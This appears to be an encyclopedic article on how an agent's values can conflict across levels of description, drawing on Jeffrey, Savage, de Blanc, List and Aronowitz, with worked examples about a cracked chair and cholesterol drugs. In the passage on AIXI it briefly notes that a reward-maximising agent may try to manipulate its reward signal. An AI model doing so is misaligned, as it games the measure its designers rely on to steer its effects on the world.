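# Inconsistent preferences across levels of description

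## Values at several levels of description, and how they come to conflict

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options based on what it believes and wants, such as a person, a company, or perhaps a computer program. Most agents can describe the same situation in more than one way. A wooden chair is a mass of molecules, a piece of furniture, and a thing its owner likes or dislikes, and an agent may care about facts of each kind. This usually causes no trouble, but the best option judged by the molecules may not be the best judged by the furniture or by the owner's feelings. An agent shows cross-level inconsistency when it ranks the same options differently depending on the level of description it uses. Philosophers, decision theorists and researchers in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it takes for something in the world to pursue goals) have each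 worked on parts of this problem, often under other names, and they disagree about whether such inconsistency is a mistake.

### Levels, maps and cells

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing the states and things in a situation. In *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, the philosopher Christian List (2022) gives as examples the vocabulary of fundamental physics, which includes particles, fields and forces, and that of psychology, which includes beliefs and desires. Each vocabulary makes some distinctions and omits others. List makes this exact by treating a level as a way of sorting all possible states of the world into groups, where two states belong to the same group if they have the same description in that vocabulary.

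Three coins in a row can be described at two levels. A fine description lists the face of each coin, which gives eight possible states. A coarse description lists only the number of heads, which leaves four. The coarse-graining map assigns each fine state to the coarse state it realises, so it sends HTT, THT and TTH (H for heads, T for tails) to "one head". Those three arrangements form a cell, the set of all fine states that share one coarse description. In symbols, if *W* is the set of fine states, *W′* the set of coarse states and *s*: *W* → *W′* the map, then the cell of a coarse state *c* is {*w* in *W* : *s*(*w*) = *c*}. Every fine state is in exactly one cell, and every coarse state is realised by at least one fine state.

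The map runs only from the arrangement to the number of heads, because different arrangements can have the same number. Levels also don't have to fall in a single order from lowest to highest. In List's example, biology and geology may each be higher than physics without either being higher than the other.

A utility function represents value by assigning numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers options with higher expected numbers (the expected number is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The numbers represent only the agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who considers Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff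 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If they are assigned 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must be 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, because only the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful.

A utility function is defined on the states of a particular level, and it can't always be carried over to another level. Someone who wants as many heads as possible has a utility function *u* on the coarse states. This extends to the fine states by giving each arrangement *w* the utility of its cell, *u*(*s*(*w*)). Someone who cares only whether the first coin shows heads assigns 1 to HTT and 0 to THT and TTH. All three arrangements lie in the same cell, so no single utility for "one head" can be right. A utility function on the fine states carries over to the coarse states only if it is constant within every cell.

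### Why an agent works with several levels at once

An agent can't avoid conflicts between levels by describing the world only at the finest one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, explain that such an agent is smaller than its world and has no room for an exact model of it. The model would also have to include every detail of the agent itself, and an agent can't fit inside its own head (*Embedded World-Models*, a web version of the same material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Even a model of one part of the world can be too large at the finest level. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Reductionism*, gives the example of an engineer's computer model of the airflow around a Boeing 747, which may contain nothing that stands for a quark. Yudkowsky argues that a model built from quarks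 would predict better, but that it would take too long to run and all the computers in the world could not have stored it.

So the agent needs a multi-level world model, one that describes the same world at several levels and moves between them. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to having several Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities) that represent the world with different degrees of accuracy. Limited processing power forces the agent to rely mainly on the less accurate ones, and it must decide when to switch to a better one. They think standard probability theory has no good account of how to do this. According to the *ontology identification* entry on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, a realistic agent would choose the level to suit the task, thinking about wings when doing aerodynamics, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering.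 Switching levels is fairly harmless if the agent only makes predictions, but if it also has values at each level, its preferences can change when its task does.

The levels also do not match exactly, because one coarse state can include molecular arrangements that lead to different outcomes. In the coarse state "a cracked chair, with someone about to sit on it", for example, the joint will hold under some arrangements and split under others. Physical law may determine the outcome for each arrangement, but someone working with the coarse description can only give odds. List treats it as a general feature of coarse-graining that a system can be deterministic at one level and a matter of chance at another.

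Demski and Garrabrant also allow for serious contradictions between the models, and they leave open how the agent should respond. It might ignore them, since everyone understands high-level models to be approximations, or one of the models might be wrong and need revision. Their passage is about conflicting beliefs, though, and ignoring the contradiction is harder to justify when values conflict. A rough belief about airflow can be checked against a more accurate one, but it is far from obvious that a liking for sturdy chairs is a rough version of some more accurate attitude to molecules.

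Demski and Garrabrant also observe that the things an agent values may be absent from finer, "better" models of the world. They think it fair to say that everything humans value exists only in high-level models. They see an advantage in this, because people do not define their values at the low level and so can keep them when physics changes radically. In a footnote, they ask what happens to values when the high level changes radically, but they do not answer the question.

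### The difference from an ontological crisis

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values use terms that its new model of the world no longer contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a fixed temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, it cannot apply its utility function until it translates the function into the new terms. De Blanc proposes a procedure for this translation. People go through something similar, as in LessWrong's example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of goals that made sense only within the old view of life.

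Cross-level inconsistency can arise without the change of model that an ontological crisis requires. An agent can keep the same multi-level model throughout its life, with every term well defined, and still rank its options one way by molecules and another way by objects. This agent has conflicting rankings, whereas an agent in an ontological crisis lacks a ranking because the old one has stopped applying and nothing has replaced it. Demski and Garrabrant likewise list multi-level modelling and ontological crises as separate open problems, although they discuss the two together.

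A remedy for ontological crises need not resolve conflicts between values at different levels of description. A reader commenting on *Embedded World-Models* (2018), the forum copy of the MIRI text, suggested that an agent could keep its values while inventing new models by always keeping the model in which it first defined them. That might prevent an ontological crisis, but it doesn't help an agent that had values in several models from the start.

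### Ann's chair

Ann owns an old wooden chair with a crack in it. An agent, who may be Ann or a friend, has to decide whether to keep the chair as it is (K), repair it with new wood (R), or swap it for a new chair (S). At the level of molecules, the agent values the share of the original wood that remains. At the level of objects, it values sturdiness. At the level of agents, it values how much Ann likes the result. She would enjoy a new chair most, and she finds a visible repair uglier than the crack.

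| Level | What the agent values there | K: keep | R: repair | S: swap | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Share of original wood | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | K-R-S |
| Objects | Sturdiness | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | R-S-K |
| Agents | Ann's liking | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | S-K-R |

Each option ranks first at one level, second at another and last at the third. So the agent has no clear favourite, and it cannot discard any option for being worse than another at every level. The agent knows all nine numbers, and it knows that "the chair with 60 per cent of its original wood", "the chair with sturdiness 0.9" and "the chair Ann likes least" are the same chair, so nothing in the example involves ignorance.

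The conflict does not depend on the molecular values in the table's top row. R ranks above S on sturdiness and below S on Ann's liking, and both of those are high-level matters. Someone who accepts Demski and Garrabrant's claim about human values might fairly object that people don't care about molecules. A person who wants the original wood kept presumably wants it because it was her grandmother's. Agents with values at the molecular level may be rarer than the table suggests. The models also need not be higher or lower than one another. The commenter on *Embedded World-Models* pointed out that one model might group people into families, another into organisations and a third into ideologies, with none of the three strictly above the others. An agent with values attached to each could rank the same policy differently by family and by organisation.

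### Three cases that look alike

The table could equally describe an agent making an ordinary trade-off between values, like a car buyer who wants both speed and safety. Such an agent gives weights to original wood, sturdiness and Ann's liking, and combines them into one overall ranking. The three separate rankings still differ, but they are only inputs to the agent's preference. It will give the same answer about what it wants whether we ask in terms of chemistry or carpentry. Whether the agent in the table is like this depends on how it uses the nine numbers, which the table doesn't show.

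Cross-level inconsistency in the strict sense occurs when an agent assigns one option different values under two descriptions and treats each value as its overall verdict when using that description. For example, the agent wants to keep the chair, all things considered, when it thinks about molecules, but wants to repair it, all things considered, when it thinks about objects. The two descriptions must rank the options differently. A difference in R's score, such as 0.6 in one row and 0.9 in another, does not by itself show inconsistency, because the zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary.

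Two levels can, however, rank the options in the same order and still conflict when the agent faces a risk, because the gaps between their values differ. Suppose another level has the same K-R-S order as the molecular level, with K still at 1 and S at 0, but R at 0.3 instead of 0.6. The agent must choose between R for certain and a coin toss between K and S, which has an expected value of 0.5. It chooses R if it uses the molecular values, since 0.6 is more than 0.5, but the toss if it uses the other level's values.

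Either situation is also easy to confuse with one in which a value has no counterpart at another level. At the level of objects, a chair made entirely of original wood and an equally sturdy replica may occupy the same cell, because a vocabulary that covers only sturdiness cannot express the difference between them. The problem is subtler when translating to a lower level. Ann's liking presumably depends on molecules, hers and the chair's, in the sense that it could not differ unless some molecule differed. Her liking therefore corresponds to some set of molecular states, but it does not follow that anyone could describe that set in the language of molecules. List argues this by counting. If there are infinitely many low-level states, there are uncountably many sets of them, while a language of the usual kind has only countably many sentences, so almost every set goes undescribed. This proves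 that a translation is not guaranteed, but not that any particular concept lacks one, because the sets people have coined words for are hardly a random sample of all the sets there are.

Even where a translation exists, it can leave something to decide. *Ontology identification* describes an agent built to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the agent learns that atoms have nuclei, it must decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon for its purposes. Neither its old value nor the physics can settle this. LessWrong compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains have some of the parts of a person's but not all. In both examples, the agent has a ranking at one level and a gap at another, which is not yet a conflict because it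 doesn't hold two opposed rankings. The agent in the chair example is in conflict because at every level it has a value complete enough to rank all three options.

An agent with opposed rankings could turn its problem into a trade-off by treating the three verdicts as considerations and choosing a weight for each. The four main views of cross-level inconsistency differ in large part over whether it should.

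One view is that such inconsistency is an error, because an option's value should not change when the agent redescribes the option in a way it knows to be equivalent. Another is that it can be rational, because the description under which an agent chooses may be part of what the agent values. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has summaries which many different minds will converge on as concepts, and some researchers hope these summaries will identify a privileged level, one whose ranking should prevail when levels conflict. The remaining view is that no level is privileged, and that the agent must combine the rankings much as a committee combines its members' votes.

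## The view that one ranking must hold under every description

People who regard cross-level inconsistency as an error think an option should keep its value under every description the agent knows to be equivalent. This requirement is called extensionality. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, gave an early argument for it in "Truth and Probability" (1926). He worked out how to measure a person's beliefs and desires from the bets they would accept, and showed that if the person's preferences are consistent, their beliefs obey the laws of probability. He remarked that the choices of anyone who broke those laws would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered, which would be absurd, and that a cunning bettor could then take the person's money whatever happened.

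Ramsey was writing about bets, but his remark applies fairly directly to levels of description. Suppose the agent choosing Ann's chair prefers keeping it when a restorer talks about original wood, and prefers repairing it when a carpenter talks about sturdiness. Whichever chair ends up in Ann's room will have its wood, its sturdiness and its effect on her all at once, and neither speaker's words change any of them. Yet the agent's choice depends on who spoke last, and it's hard to see why someone who wants a good chair should leave the decision to that.

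The requirement applies only to equivalences the agent knows about, so a shopper who has never heard that acetylsalicylic acid is aspirin can pay more for one than for the other without being irrational. It also doesn't favour any particular ranking. The agent may settle on K-R-S, R-S-K or another order, provided it keeps the same order when the description changes.

Coarse and fine descriptions are usually not equivalent, so extensionality doesn't apply to them directly. "One head" leaves out which coin shows it, so it doesn't mean the same as HTT. But it is equivalent to the list "HTT or THT or TTH". An agent that obeys extensionality must therefore give "one head" the same value as that list, so it needs a way to value a list of possibilities.

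### From fine values to coarse ones

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey supplied one in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey attached values to propositions, which can be as detailed or as vague as one likes. As Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, explains, an agent in this theory prefers one proposition to another when it would rather learn that the first is true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each of them is if the proposition holds. For a coarse description *c* whose cell contains the fine states *x*,

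V(*c*) = Σ P(*x* | *c*) *u*(*x*),

where *u*(*x*) is the value of the fine state and P(*x* | *c*) is its probability given *c*.

The rule can be applied to a medical case from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers find that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol has two components, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A drug that "raises total cholesterol" does so by raising either HDL or LDL. Using invented figures, suppose that raising HDL is worth +10 to the agent and raising LDL is worth −10, and that the agent gives these a probability of 0.7 and 0.3. The coarse description is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.

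Suppose the agent accepts all of this but scores the drug directly at −2 when it thinks only about total cholesterol. If going without treatment scores 0, the agent will refuse the drug when it thinks about total cholesterol and take it when it thinks about HDL and LDL. It knows that both descriptions refer to the same drug, so it is inconsistent.

The averaging rule doesn't show which of the numbers is wrong. If the probability of raising HDL were 0.4, the average would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2, exactly the agent's direct score. If the agent arrived at −2 through long experience with similar drugs, most of which raised LDL, it should revise the 0.7. To find out which number is wrong, the agent needs evidence about what the drug does in patients. Consistency alone gives no reason to think the fine level must correct the coarse one, though people who hold this view often speak as if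 it must.

An observer also couldn't tell from the agent's preferences alone that it is inconsistent. An agent that ranked "raises total cholesterol" above both raising HDL and raising LDL would be inconsistent whatever it believed, because an average always lies between the best and the worst of the things averaged. But the ranking "raising HDL, no treatment, the drug, raising LDL" fits this rule for someone who thinks the drug usually raises LDL. Only the agent's stated belief of 0.7 makes it inconsistent. Joyce describes a general version of this difficulty. In Jeffrey's theory, different pairs of probabilities and values can produce the same preferences, unless there is no limit to how good or bad things can be. Joyce concludes that beliefs need rules of their own because rules for preferences aren't enough.

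### Why the division doesn't matter

Jeffrey's rule is partition invariant, which means that its verdicts do not depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. In Joyce's presentation, the value of a proposition *X* is

V(*X*) = Σ P(*E* | *X*) V(*X* and *E*),

where the *E*s can be any set of propositions of which exactly one is true. The reason is simple. The agent can average within each *E* and then average the results, but the weights multiply, since P(*E* | *X*) × P(*x* | *X* and *E*) is just P(*x* | *X*) for any fine state *x* in *E*. Averaging in two stages therefore gives the same total as averaging once.

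Suppose a chemist tells the agent that HDL comes in large and small particles, equally good for the patient, and that the drug raises the large kind with probability 0.5 and the small kind with probability 0.2. The drug is now worth 5 + 2 − 3, which is still 4. A second agent doesn't know the probabilities and treats every possibility on its list as equally likely. It values the drug at 0 when the list is HDL and LDL, and at 10/3 once HDL is split into large and small. This agent now wants the drug, although the patient's prospects haven't changed.

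The divisions don't have to be nested either. An agent that divides a policy's effects by family, organisation or ideology will get the same value each time if it uses the same probabilities and the same *u*. So an agent that follows Jeffrey's rule can reason in whichever vocabulary is convenient without creating a conflict between levels.

Averaging passes values up from the fine level, but it needs a single *u* to begin with, and the agent has to decide beforehand which values to put into it. In the chair example, the agent could include only the value of the original wood. Averaging would then produce consistent values at every level, and Ann's liking would matter only as a clue to how much old wood is left. That agent would satisfy extensionality while ignoring most of what it cared about.

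### When the coarse level is good enough

An agent that doesn't know the probabilities inside a cell can skip the averaging and use one value for that coarse state only if *u* is constant within the cell, because an average of equal numbers is the same whatever the weights.

Spirtes and Scheines describe a population in which this condition holds for one disease and fails for another. In this version of their example, the chance of heart disease is 10 per cent when total cholesterol is low, 30 per cent when it is medium and 80 per cent when it is high, whether a medium level comes from HDL or LDL. Someone who cares only about heart disease can use total cholesterol and ignore its components. But HDL also causes a second disease, with a chance of 90 per cent when HDL is high and 20 per cent when it is low. Someone who also cares about that disease can't ignore the components, since two patients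 with the same medium level of total cholesterol may face very different risks. Whether a coarse description is good enough therefore depends on what the agent values as well as on the facts.

Exact constancy is also unlikely. In the heart disease case, it requires the two ways of having medium cholesterol to carry exactly the same risk. Spirtes and Scheines point out that faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal inference, rules out such coincidences, and that it is usually justified on the grounds that the coincidences almost never occur in many families of models. Spirtes and Scheines have to weaken the assumption to allow for variables like the cholesterol level in this case.

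If *u* is only approximately constant within cells, the agent's loss from choosing by coarse values is still bounded. Suppose that *u* varies by at most *e* within any cell, and that the agent gives each cell a value between the lowest and highest *u* in it. The coarse value of any outcome is then off by at most *e*, and so is the expected value of any option. Let A be the option with the highest coarse expected value and B the option with the highest true expected value. A's true value is at least its coarse value minus *e*. A's coarse value is at least B's coarse value, which is at least B's true value minus *e*. So the agent loses at most 2*e* by choosing A. If it always uses the midpoint of the range within a cell, each value is off by at most half of *e*, and it loses at most *e*.

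This bound is more useful when the options' values are further apart. If the sturdiness scores for Ann's chair were coarse values with *e* = 0.05, the agent could safely prefer the repaired chair, at 0.9, to the cracked one, at 0.1. It couldn't be sure that the repaired chair is better than the new one, at 0.8, because the true values might both be 0.85. In the drug example, *u* varies by 20 within the cell, so the bound is 40, which guarantees nothing because the best and worst outcomes are only 20 apart.

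The averages are wrong when an act changes the probabilities inside a cell. Suppose the agent has calculated that a drug that raises total cholesterol is worth 4. A second drug also raises total cholesterol, but it raises HDL only 40 per cent of the time. By the coarse value, the second drug beats no treatment by 4, but its actual value is −2, so no treatment is better.

The same mistake is easy to make with real statistics. In the first version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, the two components of cholesterol have opposite effects on the heart. A patient with medium cholesterol has a 10 per cent chance of heart disease if HDL is the high component and an 80 per cent chance if LDL is. About 73 per cent of people with medium cholesterol have high LDL, so a doctor who only learns that a patient's level is medium should put the risk at about 61 per cent. A doctor who brings a patient to a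 medium level by raising HDL should expect a risk of 10 per cent. The rate over the whole population is about 48 per cent, so bringing cholesterol to the medium level can help or harm, depending on which component is raised.

Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to answer the question of what setting cholesterol to medium would do. One could give the full range of possible effects, put probabilities on the underlying components (which amounts to Jeffrey's averaging), or say that the question as posed has no determinate answer. They warn against reporting a single figure as if it were the only one possible. A randomised trial of one drug would produce such a figure, they add, without showing that changing cholesterol another way could have a completely different result.

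The agent can deal with this by attaching its values to the coarse state together with the act that produces it. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities it should then use. Jeffrey's original rule uses the probabilities the agent would have on learning that it had performed the act. Causal decision theorists object that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it, and they want probabilities for what the act would cause. Joyce agrees with them, but finds that the usual formulation of causal decision theory is not partition invariant. He keeps Jeffrey's averaging but replaces the ordinary probabilities with those that hold on the supposition that the agent performs the act. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) raises the same objection to David Lewis's version of the theory, and uses causal models to extend it to decisions described only coarsely.

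When a plan has several steps, a good coarse model must also let the agent predict the model's own next state. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, a forum post presented as early-stage research, gives the example of a robot that has to catch a ball. The robot could track only whether it has caught the ball. That is all it cares about, so *u* is constant within each of the two cells, but knowing that it hasn't caught the ball yet barely helps it predict whether it will. In technical terms, the condition is that the diagram commutes: letting the world run and then describing the result coarsely should give the same answer as describing the world coarsely and then running the coarse model.

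The post uses an urn of coloured balls to illustrate a failure. Someone draws balls and records only the number of blue balls so far multiplied by the number of red ones. If the product is 4, they may have drawn four blue balls and one red, or two of each. Another blue ball would make the product 5 in the first case and 6 in the second. So even someone who cares only about the product has to keep more detailed records to plan for it.

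There may be no single smallest model that meets both conditions. In the post, one model is finer than another if the second can be computed from the first, and many pairs of models can't be compared this way because each contains something the other leaves out. A defender of extensionality can accept this, because any two models that include the agent's whole utility function and predict correctly will rank the agent's plans the same way.

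### From coarse values to fine ones

An agent can also pass values in the other direction by giving each fine state the value of its cell, as in the coin example. This requires no probabilities, but it makes the agent indifferent between the states within a cell.

Inheritance doesn't remove a conflict like the one over Ann's chair. The molecular states would inherit one set of values from the chair's sturdiness and another from Ann's liking for it, so the agent would have competing utility functions on the same states. It could compare them state by state, but it would still have to choose between them or combine them.

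The procedure also assumes that the agent knows which fine states realise which coarse ones. An agent that discovers a new model for itself may not know this. De Blanc offers a way to work out the correspondence for finite-state models, in which the world is always in one of a limited number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state.

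1. Look for a translation φ from the new model's states to the old model's. It may be uncertain, so that one new state corresponds to several old ones with different probabilities. Look for a second translation in the opposite direction as well.
2. Take each action in turn and predict its result in the new model. Then make the same prediction by a detour: translate the starting state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The two predictions should match as closely as possible. Do the same starting from the old model.
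3. Compare observations. The old model's observation probabilities, applied to translated states, should be close to the new model's, and vice versa.
4. Measure every mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. Choose the pair of translations that makes the total smallest.
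5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by φ.

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can step left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A computer search that started from random translations and gradually improved them found several different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. In it, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, the second and fourth positions correspond to the old second and third, and the middle position is split almost evenly between those two. The right end gets a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect.

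The example is easy because the goal is at an end, which the agent can identify from its own observations. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second of the four positions, the same φ would make the second new position worth 1 and the middle one 0.503. It is not obvious that standing in the middle should count as half a success. De Blanc describes a round trip from one model to the other and back as nearly recovering the original information, but in his figures an agent that starts in the middle position returns to it with a probability of about 0.28 and otherwise almost always ends up next to it.

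Step 5 has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, but its weights measure similarity rather than probability. A probability of 0.7 that the drug raises HDL is a claim about patients, and a trial could show that it is wrong. The 0.503 is a measure of how closely a position in one model resembles a position in another, so observing the corridor further would not correct it.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it is defined only for certain kinds of model and that large models would take too much computation. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. He leaves time steps of different lengths, continuous models, and larger models with more structure to others. He also wonders whether an agent should keep its uncertainty about which model is right separate from its uncertainty about which state it is in. It might instead have a single large model with utilities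 for only some of the states, and generalise from those to the rest.

One suggestion is that an agent should always keep the model in which it first defined its values, so that it needs no new utility function. If it evaluated every option in that model, it would have one ranking, and extensionality would follow. But the agent would still have to translate its plans into the old vocabulary. If it plans to walk to the fourth of five positions, it must decide which of the old model's four positions that corresponds to, and this requires something like φ. The old model may also have been badly wrong, in which case the agent would keep judging everything by distinctions that don't exist in the world.

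De Blanc considers a more drastic way to keep the vocabulary fixed, which is to define the agent's values only over its own observations. The set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way, trying to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc rejects the approach because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a stand-in for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

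### Savage's small worlds

Jeffrey's rule looks even better when compared with its rival, the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage separated states of the world, acts and consequences. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and its value is the sum over all states of each state's probability times the utility of its consequence. Savage intended a state to leave out nothing relevant, but he recognised that real decisions use much cruder descriptions, which he called small worlds. The small-worlds problem is that a crude description may give a different answer from a full one.

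An agent's ranking of two bets can change with the description of their consequences, even in a simple case. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. Ride tickets for an outdoor fair are worth 3 each to the agent if it is dry and 1 each if it rains. One bet pays two tickets if it rains, and another pays one ticket if it is dry. On a full description, the rain bet is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the dry bet 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent should take the dry bet. If the consequences are described only as numbers of tickets, each with a utility of 1, the rain bet is still worth 1 but the dry bet is worth 0.5, so by Savage's formula the agent should take the rain bet.

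Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer even if the agent divides the possibilities by the number of tickets. The agent values winning one ticket *given that it took the dry bet*. That bet pays only in dry weather, so the ticket is worth 3 and the bet is worth 1.5. In Savage's formula, by contrast, the consequence "one ticket" must have the same utility wherever it occurs.

A small world can also satisfy all of Savage's axioms, his conditions for rational preference, and still yield a different probability from the larger world. Suppose a researcher watches the agent choose among bets that pay *r* tickets if it rains and *d* tickets if it is dry. Their true value to the agent is 0.5*r* + 1.5*d*, which is twice 0.25*r* + 0.75*d*. The agent therefore chooses exactly as someone would who valued every ticket equally and thought the chance of dry weather was 75 per cent. Savage's axioms also require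 states that can be divided without limit, which a spinner with a continuous dial would provide. The researcher would then infer the wrong probability from these orderly preferences, since the agent believes the chance of dry weather is 50 per cent.

The error does harm when someone uses the result elsewhere. Suppose the agent is offered a choice between £2 if it rains and £1 if it is dry, and values money equally in any weather. A calculation with the 75 per cent figure favours the dry bet, at 75p against 50p. The agent's real belief favours the rain bet, at £1 against 50p. An agent's preferences can thus be consistent at one level and inconsistent at another, and checking them only within the first level won't reveal this.

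Joyce thinks Savage's formula is sure to be right only for "grand world" decisions, in which the consequences settle everything the agent cares about. Real people face small-world decisions, so he thinks a theory of rational choice must be partition invariant. He has a related complaint about Savage's proofs, which need acts whose consequences are equally desirable in all circumstances. "A ticket whatever the weather" isn't such an act for this agent, although it looks like one. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum post, also prefers Jeffrey's framework, but for a different reason. It starts from an agent that is part of the physical world and must be able to think about itself, and objects that Savage's framework forces such an agent to consider things the agent believes are impossible.

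### The objection from limited agents

The main objection to this view is that no real agent can do the calculation it requires. An agent smaller than its world can't list the molecular states that realise "a repaired chair", let alone give each one a probability and a utility, so if the chair's correct value is an average over those states, nobody has ever known it.

Savage made much the same point about his own theory. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son quotes him as writing that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess on this principle. Savage compared the principle to the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasted it with the proverb about crossing bridges when you come to them. *Making decisions in large worlds* builds on this contrast. It calls a world small if the agent can always look before leaping, and large if the agent can't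 cross some bridges until it comes to them. The paper argues that a general answer to rational decision in large worlds has to come from outside Bayesian decision theory, which includes both Savage's and Jeffrey's theories.

The usual reply is that extensionality is an ideal, which an agent can approach without ever reaching. Partition invariance helps because it lets an agent check the levels it actually uses against one another, without starting from the finest level. The agent that scores the drug at −2 can find its mistake by comparing that score with four other numbers it already accepts, without modeling any cholesterol molecules. The 2*e* bound also helps, since an agent can sometimes tell, without looking at every state in a cell, that nothing inside it could matter much. In related work, *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) consider an agent that becomes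 aware of new possibilities over time, and look for conditions under which its limited model is still an adequate small world for a given decision.

Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, adds that rival theories have the same difficulty. Greco was responding to psychologists who advocate conviction narrative theory, the view that people decide with the help of stories about how things will turn out. They had faulted probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world problems and praised their own theory for succeeding on small-world ones, which Greco calls a double standard. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to replace expected utility with another method that also works only on simplified problems. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know how to act in a grand world, because expected utility still has the difficulty there.

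Satisfying extensionality more closely can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose the agent that scores the drug at −2 from experience believes that it raises HDL 70 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent. If the agent restores consistency by raising the drug's score to 4, it will start taking a harmful drug that its low score had led it to refuse. A defender of the view can correctly reply that the agent should have revised its probability instead, but the agent can't know this without more evidence.

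*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) raises a more basic doubt than the shortage of computing power. Savage's defenders often held that his axioms describe rational preference, so people's violations of them are not evidence against them. Shafer replies that the argument for the axioms relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. On his account, people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small worlds in which they make these judgements. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument that compares the decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance, and sometimes a different argument is more convincing.

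If Shafer is right, the agent may have no fine-grained utilities to average. This matters for the reply that extensionality is an ideal to approximate, because an approximation needs a target. The cholesterol example had a plausible one, since a patient who understands what HDL and LDL do has good reason to care about them more than about their total. But Ann, who is fond of her grandmother's chair, could study its molecules for years without finding out how much each arrangement of them was worth to her.

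## The view that the description is part of what is valued

Ann may be fond of her chair as the chair her grandmother owned, and this fondness need not be a rough estimate of how much she values its molecules. Several philosophers argue that some of an agent's values can depend on descriptions in this way, so the agent may rationally value an option differently after redescribing it. Their claims range from one about how people plan to a much stronger one, that a rational person can rank the same option in two ways while knowing it is the same option.

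### Masha's lunch

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept its laws. She later became an atheist and rejected rules such as the separation of meat and dairy. Her speech, feelings and choices now fit a secular life, but she still sets Shabbat apart from the rest of the week, divides her days at sunset, and asks herself when planning lunch, "should I have meat or dairy?" Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her old life, and that these values remain in how she divides up the possibilities.

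Aronowitz makes the argument in terms of reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent learns from rewards how to act. At each step the world is in a state *s* and the agent takes an act *a*. The world then moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent may receive a reward, which is a single number. In one basic method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow each act in each state, with later rewards counting for less. After each act it revises the estimate:

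Q_new(*s*, *a*) = Q_old(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *b*) − Q_old(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, α sets how fast it learns, γ sets how much future reward counts, and the maximum is over the acts *b* available to it in the new state.

An agent's state space divides the world and the agent's own acts into the units it plans with, and the agent can attach Q-values only to those units. Suppose Masha's estimate for "meat" at lunch is 2, she eats a spicy chicken curry with a reward of 5, and nothing later depends on lunch. With a learning rate α of 0.1, her estimate for "meat" rises to 2 + 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 2.3, and she will lean towards meat tomorrow. If she had sorted lunches into spicy and mild, the same meal and reward would have raised her estimate for "spicy" instead, and she would lean towards spicy food.

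Aronowitz chose this framework because a reward belongs only to a moment in time. Defining a utility function requires first dividing the world into outcomes, but defining reward does not, so one can ask whether reward alone determines what an agent values. On the simplest theory it does, because to value something is to receive reward in situations connected with its existence or well-being.

Aronowitz accepts this theory for some artificial agents. Someone designing a robot to escape from hedge mazes can fix the rewards first and then look for the best state space. The designer scores each state space by the reward the robot's best plan would earn with it, minus a penalty for the computation needed to find that plan. A flat grid might do well. A robot that trims the hedges would need to represent their height, and one that clears the paths would need to represent the weight of the obstacles.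 An observer who saw only the three state spaces could probably guess which robot had which job, but the designer derived each state space from the rewards, so it adds no values beyond them.

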